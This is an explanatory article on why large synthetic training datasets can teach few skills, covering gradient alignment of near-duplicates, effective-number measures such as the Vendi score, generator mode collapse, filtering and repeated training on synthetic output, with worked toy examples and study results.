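# Why many synthetic training examples can teach few skills, and how the difference is measured

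## What the number of examples does not tell you

Synthetic training data is text that a program writes for a model to learn from. The program is now usually a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) and can therefore write almost any kind of text. Developers like synthetic data because producing it takes little human work. A person might write ten good maths problems in an afternoon, while a script that sends one prompt to a language model a hundred thousand times gets back a hundred thousand problems with solutions.

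The number of examples in a synthetic dataset is a poor guide to what a model can do after training on it, though people who release these datasets tend to state it first. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models for competitive programming on synthetic tasks alone, kept the dataset at 64,000 examples and varied the number of tasks: 64,000 with one solution each, 16,000 with four, or 8,000 with eight. The more distinct tasks the dataset had, the better the resulting model did. A model with two weights is enough to show most of the reason.

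### Generators, students and tests

A *synthetic example* is a training item that a model or program wrote. The model that writes it is the *generator*, and the model that trains on it is the *student model*; they may be the same model. In most recipes, according to *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024), an existing model produces many prompts and answers, and a filter then removes the bad ones. The developer usually shows the generator a *seed*, an existing example or document, and asks for something new but similar.

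In *Prismatic Synthesis*, for example, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) took their seeds from two collections of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They prompted a 72-billion-weight generator with five randomly chosen seeds to write a new problem and its solution, and repeated this until they had 1.5 million problems. The student model was much smaller, with about a billion weights.

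The student can learn in two main ways. In *fine-tuning*, the developer takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller set of prompts with the wanted answers. At every step, the training program computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave the wanted answer a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task without an answer to copy. Each recorded attempt is called a *rollout*. The attempts often take place inside an *environment*, a software world with tools, files, rules and a checker. The checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning, the synthetic part is usually the task or the environment.

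A student can be tested on items that resemble its training examples (an *in-distribution test*) or on items from a different source or of a different kind (an *out-of-distribution test*). Jung and colleagues took their seeds from GSM8K and MATH, so the test problems in those collections were in-distribution for their students. Their out-of-distribution tests were seven other maths benchmarks, including SAT questions and college maths. Havrilla and colleagues concluded from the literature that the quality of training data (roughly, whether the examples are correct and on target) mostly improves in-distribution results, while its diversity mostly improves out-of-distribution results. If that is right, a developer who runs only in-distribution tests could train on a very narrow dataset and never notice.

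### Why near-duplicates push a model the same way

A *near-duplicate* is an example that differs from another in wording, names or numbers but is solved the same way. "A train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours; how far does it go?" and the same question about a cyclist at 20 km/h are near-duplicates. Intuitively, the cyclist question teaches a model little that the train question doesn't, and a short derivation shows why.

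Write $\ell(w, z)$ for the loss of a model with weights $w$ on an example $z$. The *loss gradient* $\nabla \ell(w, z)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$ against it, to $w' = w - \eta \nabla \ell(w, z)$, so the gradient is (up to its sign) the direction in which the example pushes the model. Now take some other example $z'$. For a small step, its loss changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights, which gives

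$$\ell(w, z') - \ell(w', z') \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(w, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w, z').$$

The dot on the right is the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. If it is about zero, the loss on $z'$ stays about the same, and if it is negative, the loss on $z'$ rises.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this approximation to build a method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples. They tested the approximation on a network that reads handwritten digits, comparing the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. The network was small and the task easy, and the formula needs adjusting for optimisers other than plain gradient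 descent. Still, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from the same dot product for language models and note that it carries over, term by term and with different weightings, to more general fine-tuning objectives.

Near-duplicates have nearly parallel gradients. The dot product of their gradients is then about as large as the dot product of one gradient with itself, so a gradient step on the train problem has nearly the same effect as a step on the cyclist problem would have had.

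Additional examples of a skill also change the model less as it learns that skill. Ren and colleagues derive the learning signal at each token as the target minus the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the signal on that token is 0.8. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the signal is 0.01. An example affects the weights only through this signal, so by the time a model solves speed-times-time problems with confidence, the thousandth one barely changes it.

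Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether texts with the same meaning have aligned gradients. They altered 1,000 educational web pages by swapping characters, dropping words, capitalising every other letter, or translating them into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradient of each altered page with that of its original, using pairs of unrelated English pages as the baseline. In weaker models, several kinds of alteration, including translation, left the two gradients no closer than those of unrelated pages. In more capable models, the two gradients were consistently closer than the baseline. So what counts as a near-duplicate depends on the model being trained, and the same dataset can be effectively smaller for a more capable model.

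Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose a dataset of $n$ examples contains $K$ equally common meanings, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning rather than surface form. Then the dataset behaves like

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent examples. Put in ten meanings and $\rho = 0.5$. A thousand examples are then worth 19.6 independent ones, and ten thousand are worth 20.0. The extra nine thousand bought less than half an example.

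The formula assumes that texts with different meanings have unrelated gradients. This is surely too simple, since two algebra problems have something in common even when their solutions differ. The paper's training runs also tested the effect of same-meaning text only indirectly. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford models large enough to recognise same-meaning texts reliably, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case stand-in, in models of 34 to 344 million weights. Drawing repeatedly from a small pool of documents did little harm to the smallest models and progressively more to larger ones. Kazdan and colleagues therefore measured how gradients align, but they extrapolated how much same-meaning text harms very large models.

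### A model with two weights

You can see the whole effect in a model small enough to work out by hand. It has two weights and predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ from two inputs. The true weights are (1, 1), and the model starts at (0, 0). There are two training examples, with inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so the right answers are 1.1 and 0.9. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the step size is 0.5.

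The two examples are near-duplicates. Both depend almost entirely on the first weight, and at the start the cosine between their gradients (1 for parallel, 0 for unrelated) is 0.98. When training averages over both examples, each step multiplies the error in the first weight by 0.5 and the error in the second by 0.995. After 20 steps, the first weight's error is $0.5^{20}$, or about one millionth, but the second's is still $0.995^{20}$, or about 0.90, so the model has barely begun to learn the second weight.

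The model fails outside its training distribution, even though its loss fell from 0.505 to 0.004. For the input (0, 1), it returns 0.095 when the right answer is 1. An in-distribution test does not reveal this failure. For the input (1, 0.05), the model returns 1.005, which is close to the right answer of 1.05.

Now copy each example a thousand times. The gradient of a batch is an average over its members, and the average of a thousand copies is the thing copied, so every step is exactly what it was before. Adding one example of a different kind, the input (0, 1) itself, does far more:

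| Training set | Error in first weight after 20 steps | Error in second weight after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The two examples | 0.000001 | 0.90 |
| A thousand copies of each | 0.000001 | 0.90 |
| The two examples plus (0, 1) | 0.0003 | 0.024 |

Training on 2,000 examples would normally take more than 20 steps. If each batch contains one copy of each of the two original examples, a single pass over the copied dataset takes 1,000 steps, which brings the second weight's error below 0.01. A thousand passes over the original two examples would give the same result, because the copies only add training steps.

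Repeating a training example can still affect a model, even though *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) correctly shows that seeing the same prompt with the same output again adds exactly zero information. In the toy model, the two examples fully determine the solution (two equations, two unknowns), but after 20 steps gradient descent has learned only half of it. Repetition keeps moving the model along whatever direction the examples share as long as any error remains.

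Memorisation experiments show the same thing in a real language model. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, hid made-up passages of 100 tokens in books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight model on them. They measured how well an attacker could tell these passages from similar ones the model had not been trained on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One appearance of a passage gave 0.59 and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Ten near-copies, each with four tokens replaced, gave 0.87, and even with about a third of the tokens replaced the figure was 0.68. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) reports that, in the later journal version, near-copies that differ in a tenth of their text keep 60 to 80 per cent of an exact copy's effect. Remembering a passage is not a skill, but the result suggests that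 an example with a few names and numbers changed still has most of the effect of an exact copy.

### An effective number of examples

Ecologists use an alternative to raw counts that could also apply to training examples. If one of a forest's ten species makes up nearly all the trees, the forest is not much more diverse than one with a single species. Ecologists therefore calculate an *effective number*, which is how many entirely different, equally common species would be as diverse as the forest.

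Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, brought this to machine learning. Their *Vendi score* needs a list of $n$ examples and a rule, which the user chooses, that gives any pair a similarity (1 for identical, 0 for entirely different). Put all the similarities into an $n \times n$ table, divide it by $n$, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result. These are never negative and always add up to 1, so one can read them as the shares of independent kinds of content. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

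$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the exponential turns it back into a count.

Suppose 1,000 synthetic examples come from ten unrelated templates, and examples from the same template count as identical. Each template then contributes one eigenvalue, equal to its share of the dataset, and the other 990 eigenvalues are zero. If the templates are equally common, each share is 0.1, the entropy is $\ln 10$, and the Vendi score is 10. If one template instead supplies 910 examples and the other nine supply 10 each, the entropy drops to about 0.50 and the score to about 1.65. All ten templates are still present, but the dataset now scores lower than one split evenly between two templates.

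Developers can choose how much weight to give rare templates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of effective numbers that differ in this weighting. For the lopsided dataset, the version that ignores how common each template is gives 10, and the one that uses squared shares gives 1.2. A developer who worries that a skill is missing altogether would want the first version, but it is less useful to one who worries that the student will rarely see the skill in training.

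The similarity rule matters even more. In practice, similarity is usually computed from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. If differences in wording lower the similarity within each of the ten equally common templates from 1 to 0.9, the Vendi score rises from 10 to about 22. The score rises because many small differences in phrasing add up, even though the templates are the same and a student would have no more methods to learn.

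Embedding-based measures have been properly tested only recently. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran 21 of them on datasets of known composition. They separated variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). The two template datasets above, for example, have the same variety but differ in balance. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's ranking of the datasets had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order. This was a respectable result, well above that of average pairwise distance, a popular measure, though another measure reached 0.88. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a higher score does not show which of them improved.

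Embeddings can also reveal near-duplicates in bulk. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web pages and tracked the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour as the collection grew. The distance shrank at a predictable rate until the collection reached a certain size, then shrank much faster. In a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

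### Three things called diversity

Su and colleagues rightly complain that "diversity" is vague and overloaded. People who call a synthetic dataset diverse may mean at least three things. This seed problem can illustrate them: "A baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each. How much money comes in?"

A generator can vary a problem's *wording* ("What are a baker's takings on 12 loaves at 3 euros?") or its *topic* ("A nurse gives 12 patients 3 tablets each. How many tablets is that?"), but both of these problems require only multiplying 12 by 3. It can also vary *the steps needed to solve the problem*, so that this multiplication is no longer enough: "A baker sells loaves at 3 euros and rolls at 1 euro. Twenty items bring in 36 euros. How many were loaves?"

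Wording is the easiest to measure, either by counting distinct words and phrases or by compressing the file and seeing how far it shrinks. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025) gives an example where this fails. "Play the music" and "Start a song" have no words in common, so a word count rates them as completely diverse, although they are much the same request. Embeddings fix that mistake, but they would presumably place the nurse far from the baker and the two baker problems close together, which is the wrong way round if the aim is to teach new methods.

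The real-text categories in the benchmark of Su and colleagues are Wikipedia topics, so a measure that does well on them tracks topic but may not track methods of solution. To measure variety in methods, researchers have had a language model label the skills that each problem needs, or, like Jung and colleagues, computed a Vendi score from loss gradients instead of embeddings. The gradient version is more directly linked to training because of the dot-product rule, but whether it predicts what a student can do has to be tested.

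No score computed from the dataset alone can establish which kind of diversity a student model needs. The cases below test this on trained student models, mostly by keeping the number of examples fixed while varying the wording, the topics or the required solutions.

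## Why a model asked for thousands of examples repeats itself

A developer who sends one prompt to a generator 10,000 times will usually get many near-duplicates because every response comes from the same lopsided distribution. Training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to narrow that distribution. Quality filters then discard some of the unusual examples that do appear, and a generator trained on the remaining examples loses more of the rare cases.

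### One prompt gives one distribution

A generator picks each token at random according to the probabilities it predicts, so the prompt determines how likely each complete output is. Every call with the same prompt draws from the same distribution. The generator has no access to its outputs from earlier calls, so it can't use them to avoid repetition.

A model's output distribution is often very uneven. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 kept returning "Valparaíso, Chile" when prompted for a random city. It also mentions a dataset written by GPT-4 in which 59 per cent of the stories begin with "Once upon a time".

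Suppose there are 100 types of maths problem. Ten of them make up 99 per cent of the generator's output, in equal shares, and the other ninety share the last 1 per cent. An example then has a probability $p$ of 0.099 of belonging to a given common type, and 1/9,000 of belonging to a given rare one. The chance that $n$ examples include a type at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. Adding this up over all 100 types gives the expected number of types in the dataset:

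$$10\,\big[1-0.901^n\big] + 90\,\big[1-(1-1/9000)^n\big].$$

| Examples | Types present at least once | Examples per common type | Examples per rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 99 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 990 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 11 |

Coverage of 70 types out of 100 overstates the variety of the 10,000 examples, because about 9,900 of them still belong to ten types and a typical rare type appears once. The effective number of types, counting examples of the same type as identical, is about 11 at every dataset size. Collecting 100 examples of each rare type would take about 900,000 samples, compared with 10,000 from a generator that wrote every type equally often.

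Raising the *temperature* is an obvious way to reduce repetition, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Temperature is a number that divides the logarithms of the probabilities, which are then rescaled, so a higher value flattens the distribution. If it acted on whole problem types, setting it to 2 would raise the rare types' share from 1 to 23 per cent, but it acts on tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found that a few valid tokens tend to take most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid tokens. Much of the probability that a higher temperature moves away from the top tokens therefore goes to invalid ones.

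Cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens removes some valid ones if the cutoff is strict and keeps some invalid ones if it is loose. The losses compound over the length of a text. If a cutoff discards a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 points in a problem, only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, of the valid problems can still be generated.

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) tested how temperature affects student models by having an 8-billion-weight assistant model write 1,000 coding questions at each of three temperatures. The questions were more diverse at the highest temperature (1.0) than at the lowest (0.5), with average embedding similarity falling from 0.450 to 0.365, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 22.9 to 20.1 per cent.

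Asking for many examples in a single response works better, because the generator can take the earlier ones into account. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, asked for either one or twenty software requirements per prompt, keeping the total at 500 per label. Asking for twenty lowered the average similarity by 22 to 28 per cent. Classifiers trained on the twenty-per-prompt data also did better on real requirements. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 6 to 43.8 points higher across four tasks. When El-Hajjami and Salinesi also searched automatically for the prompt that gave the most diverse batch, the effect on the classifiers varied by task.

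Such prompts helped less when Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write maths problems. Asking for several problems at once raised the student model's score from about 22 to 25 per cent. Showing GPT-4o its earlier problems and asking for a different one lowered the score to about 17 per cent, even though the problems were slightly less alike. Prompts with invented characters reduced similarity the most, but mainly by changing the story in each problem rather than the maths.

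### Assistant training favours the typical answer

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers. They often then add *preference training*, in which people choose the better of two answers and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

People seem to prefer familiar answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators favour text to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and collecting more preferences does not remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed *Verbalized Sampling* as a remedy in 2025, named this effect *typicality bias*.

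A short calculation shows how strongly a mild bias could act. Preference training in its standard form looks for the distribution with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the base model's distribution $p(y)$. The solution is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. If all the answers are equally good but raters add a bonus of $\alpha \ln p(y)$ for familiarity, the solution becomes

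$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Because the exponent is above 1, probable answers become more likely and improbable ones less likely. For example, if a base model gives half of its output to ten problem types and the other half to ninety, each of the ten is nine times as likely as each of the ninety. An exponent of 2 raises that ratio to 81, and the ten types then make up 90 per cent of the output. With an exponent of 3, they make up 98.8 per cent, which is nearly the distribution in the table above.

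Zhu and colleagues gave the base and assistant versions of the same 70-billion-weight Llama model three example maths problems and had each write 1,000 more. The average similarity was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the assistant, even though the assistant ran at the higher temperature. On coding questions, the base model had the higher average similarity because it kept copying phrases from the examples.

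The narrowing probably comes more from preference training than from fine-tuning itself. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), preference objectives concentrate probability on a narrow set of favoured answers. By contrast, the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on example answers could bring a model's diversity closer to its target's, either by raising it or, in models that began with too much variety, by lowering it.

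Verbalized Sampling is meant to get around the bias without retraining. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then draws from that list. The benefit may come mostly from asking for a list, with the probabilities adding little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all answers, using simple questions with many known answers. Lists of up to 100 answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model covered 93.8 per cent of the known answers with Verbalized Sampling and 92.4 per cent with the plain request. For GPT-4o the plain request did better, at 92.8 against 87.2 per cent.

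### Filters can discard the unusual examples

The filter is often another model used as a judge, and if it wrongly rejects unusual examples, the dataset becomes narrower. Suppose the filter rejects a tenth of the examples of common types and half of the examples of rare types, and the developer keeps generating until 10,000 examples have passed. The expected number of types falls from 70 to about 52.

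Zhu and colleagues found a hint of this bias. They showed GPT-4o one synthetic item among three real ones and asked it to pick out the synthetic one. When the synthetic item was an email written by the 70-billion-weight assistant, GPT-4o wrongly picked a real email 85 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent expected from guessing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the less common real examples looked synthetic to it. If so, a filter that relied on GPT-4o's judgement would remove the kinds of examples that the dataset lacks.

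Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, tested a filter in which a model judges separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. On competition maths, the rejected items had higher difficulty ratings than the accepted ones, even among problems that people had placed at the same level. The filter rejected between 2 and 61 per cent of items in their synthetic datasets. The highest rate was for law exam questions, on which the generator was only 57 per cent accurate. But measured diversity hardly changed. On present evidence, filtering is therefore the weakest of the four causes, though a diversity score averaged over 1,000 items could easily miss the loss of a few rare types.

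### Drafting with a base model

Base models write more varied examples and assistants write cleaner ones, so Zhu and colleagues combined them in a method called BARE (short for Base-Refine). A base model drafts each example from three seeds, and an assistant model then corrects the draft under an instruction to keep its theme. One draft was a problem about 45 pupils who needed buses that hold 23 each. The base model's solution used one bus and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The assistant ruled out the van and corrected the answer to two buses.

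Zhu and colleagues trained a student of about a billion weights on 1,000 examples from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems:

| Source of the 1,000 problems | Average similarity | Student's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 21.8 |
| 70B assistant | 0.421 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.427 | 22.4 |
| 70B base model | 0.313 | 22.4 |
| GSM8K's own training problems | – | 26.6 |
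| 70B assistant, refined by itself | 0.422 | 25.4 |
| 70B base model, refined by 70B assistant | 0.305 | 29.8 |
| 70B assistant, refined by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8 |
| 70B base model, refined by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8 |

The difference between 35.8 and 17.8 combines the effects of two changes, more diverse drafts and refinement. Refining the assistant's own drafts with GPT-4o raised the student's score to 30.8 without making the problems more varied. Switching to base-model drafts added 5 points when GPT-4o refined them and 4.4 when the 70B assistant did. With 500 test questions, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so neither gain is conclusive alone, though the two are similar. Correcting the examples apparently mattered more than diversifying them, and diversity without refinement, tested with unrefined base-model drafts, had almost no effect.

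BARE's advantage over the assistant also depended on having few seeds. When the prompts drew on about 100 seeds or more, the student learned about as well from the assistant's problems as from BARE's.

Zhu and colleagues also increased the number of examples tenfold on the coding task, using the smaller Llama models as generators. The student scored 18.6 per cent before training, 20.6 after training on 1,000 examples from the assistant, and 18.1 after training on 10,000. With BARE's data, it scored 28.1 after 1,000 examples and 23.3 after 10,000. The larger runs made two passes over the data instead of four, so the number of examples was not the only difference. They still made about five times as many training steps, but no generator's larger dataset gave the student a higher score than its smaller one.

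### Planning the types before writing

When a single prompt gives a skewed distribution, a developer can write a different prompt for each type. In the 100-types example, using 100 prompts 100 times each would give 100 examples of each type, but it is difficult to know what the types are.

Davidson and colleagues built Simula, a system in which a model first lists the ways examples can vary. For a dataset of cat stories, these factors might include cat type, story format and audience. The model then expands each factor into a *taxonomy*, a tree with increasingly specific branches. At every branch it makes several proposals, and a separate call merges, corrects and extends them. Simula samples a combination from the trees, such as house cat, poem and travel enthusiast, and turns it into a prompt, in this case for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. It makes some of the prompts harder and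 checks each output against its requirements.

A type missing from the plan will probably be missing from the data. Davidson and colleagues found that taxonomies generated through repeated proposals lacked about a quarter of the entries in taxonomies made by experts. Taxonomies from a single plain prompt lacked about half.

For the training tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 512,000 examples in each of five domains, and a student model with 4 billion weights trained on samples of different sizes. The baseline used only the top level of each taxonomy, while the full system used all levels, along with varied prompts and checking. At equal numbers of examples, the full system did best in almost every comparison, and the baseline improved least as the dataset grew. On a task of classifying software weaknesses, the student's score rose from 40 per cent to about 65 and stopped improving at around 128,000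 examples. The generator scored 70, so the student may have had little left to learn from it. On grade-school maths, the student reached 75 per cent, compared with the generator's 88, and was still improving.

Davidson and colleagues also measured the diversity of 1,000 items from each dataset by the average distance between embeddings and by coverage, which is the share of taxonomy entries at each level with at least one example. Real data was sometimes more diverse than Simula's by embedding distance and sometimes less, but its coverage was almost always lower.

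The 100-types example suggests why this can happen. If ten types make up 99 per cent of a dataset, then 98 per cent of all pairs ($0.99^2$) consist of two examples from those ten types, so the average distance barely changes if the other ninety types are missing. Coverage includes every type, but counts a type with one example the same as a type with a thousand. Coverage also depends on who wrote the list of types. Here a model wrote the taxonomy and sorted the examples into it, which surely favours data written from such a plan. Davidson and colleagues conclude that real data misses large parts of a domain, but they acknowledge that this holds only if the taxonomy describes the domain well.

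### Using several generators

Dividing the work among models from different companies may add little variety, because their answers can also be similar. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

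These figures sound worse than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. So answers from two models can have a similarity of 0.71 and still express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did pass 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some excess similarity remained.

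Counting the ideas is more informative, and it still shows little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent used a river. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. But time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and nobody has a reliable set of human answers for comparison. People may well choose a river too. Rewording the request, such as by telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled one embedding measure of variety, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

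Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how training on answers from several models, rather than one, affects a student model. They took about 13,500 prompts from Dolly, a collection of prompts with human-written answers. For one dataset, a single Llama model answered every prompt. For the other, four models from different families each answered a quarter. Both datasets therefore had the same prompts and the same number of examples.

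They measured the breadth of a student's output by its *perplexity* under the original, untuned model. A perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between two equally likely tokens. For the 8-billion-weight student, the original model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.30. Perplexity was 1.26 after training on one generator's answers, 1.38 after training on four generators' answers, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four generators thus reversed the narrowing, but perplexity remained far below the level reached with human answers.

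The students trained on four generators also kept more variety in wording and predicted human answers better. Variety in meaning did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because the same Dolly questions fixed the topics in every condition. For the 8-billion-weight student, the single generator was the student model itself, so the comparison is partly between a model's own text and other models' text. Schaffelder and Gatt did not test whether four generators would produce more kinds of problem than one, or whether students trained on their output would learn more skills.

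### Training on the output again

So far the generator has stayed the same. When developers train a new generator on synthetic examples and repeat the process, the successive models can lose more and more of the original variety, which researchers call *model collapse*. (They do not all define the term in the same way.)

Chance alone causes some of the loss. The 10,000 examples above contain about 70 of the 100 types. Suppose a new generator learns their proportions perfectly and writes 10,000 more. It cannot write the 30 missing types, however many examples it produces, and many types with a single example will drop out by chance. About 55 types survive this round, and about 36 survive four rounds. If the dataset instead grows over the four rounds to 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and then 50,000 examples, about 59 survive, so extra volume slows this kind of loss.

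He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran this experiment with medical data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 5,000 real chest X-ray reports and had it write synthetic ones. For each of four further generations, they trained the original GPT-2 again, using only the reports from the generation before. They kept the number of reports at 5,000 in one series and increased it by 5,000 per generation to 25,000 in the other. They did the same with an image generator, keeping the number of X-ray images at 500 in one series and increasing it to 2,500 in the other.

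| After four generations | Fixed size | Growing to five times the size |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words (6,025 at the start) | 62 | 84 |
| Distinct medical terms (68 at the start) | 18 | 30 |
| Perplexity on real reports (about 5.4 at the start) | 211.5 | 346.6 |
| Distance of images from real ones (FID, lower is better) | about 192 | about 172 |

The extra 20,000 reports preserved 22 words and 12 medical terms, and the extra images reduced the distance from real images by about a tenth. In both image series, the share of male patients rose from 53 to 74 per cent. He et al. conclude from the perplexities that more volume made the text model worse. That conclusion is too strong, because the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209. A safer conclusion is that volume helped very little. In a larger run that began with 216,307 real reports, the vocabulary still fell from 12,078 words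 to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports.

The sampling settings are a likelier cause of losses this large than chance, since common words don't disappear by chance from thousands of reports. He and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which cuts back rare options in every generation. If a temperature of 0.7 acted on whole types in the 100-types example, it would reduce the rare types' share from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent in one round. Generating more examples with the same settings does not reverse this. The explanation remains a guess because the study did not vary these settings.

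A growing vocabulary can also be misleading. When He and colleagues repeated the process on notes about glaucoma patients with Qwen3-8B, a much larger and newer model, the number of distinct words more than tripled. The new words came mostly from irrelevant text, and terms for glaucoma subtypes became 78.5 per cent rarer.

Critics of such experiments reply that developers rarely train on synthetic data alone, and that keeping real data in the mix prevents the collapse. This is true of the types already present in the 100-types example, because a developer who puts the original 10,000 examples back into every round can't lose any of their 70 types. He and colleagues tested a version of this by making a quarter, a half or three-quarters of each generation's 5,000 reports real. The final perplexity on real reports was 8.2, 6.8 and 6.2 respectively, compared with 211.5 with no real reports. Even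 a quarter prevented almost all of the increase in perplexity, but the output still lost variety, with the generated reports down to 43 distinct words.

Checking the outputs is the other common defence. He and colleagues kept the three-quarters of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and favoured the most unusual real reports when filling the real quarter of the mix. After four generations, the vocabulary was 93 words instead of 43, still a tiny fraction of the original. Checking synthetic reports can remove errors before the next model learns them, but it cannot supply a diagnosis that the generator no longer produces, which in this design could come only from the unusual real reports.

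## Datasets of equal size made from few or many seed problems

In July 2026, four researchers made seven synthetic versions of GSM8K's training set from different numbers of seeds. Each version was about as large as the original (roughly 7,400 problems). The seeds ranged from 0.1 per cent of GSM8K (about seven problems) to 10 per cent (about 740).

### A thousand versions of seven problems

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one seed at a time and asked for a similar problem with new names and a new setting. They showed it three examples. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the rewrite has Ryan sell 8 packs of gum in September and twice as many in October. The two problems are nearly the same, except that halving has become doubling. GPT-5.2 then wrote a step-by-step solution. If the answer wasn't a positive whole number, GPT-5.4 changed the numbers until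 it was. Finally, the researchers mixed the seeds with the rewrites.

How many examples is such a dataset really worth? Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Suppose a pollster interviews $n$ people, $m$ in each village, and the answers of two people from the same village have a correlation of $r$. If a single answer has variance $\sigma^2$, each person adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the total, plus $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $m-1$ neighbours in the sample. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

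$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

With $n$ independent answers it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the poll is only as precise as one with

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent answers. Statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. If each family of rewrites is a village and $r$ is 0.9 (an illustrative value that nobody measured), the seven datasets compare as follows:

| Share of GSM8K used as seeds | Seeds (approx.) | Rewrites per seed | Independent examples if $r = 0.9$ |
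|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 | 8 |
| 0.2% | 15 | 499 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 37 | 199 | 41 |
| 1% | 74 | 99 | 82 |
| 2% | 148 | 49 | 164 |
| 5% | 370 | 19 | 409 |
| 10% | 740 | 9 | 813 |

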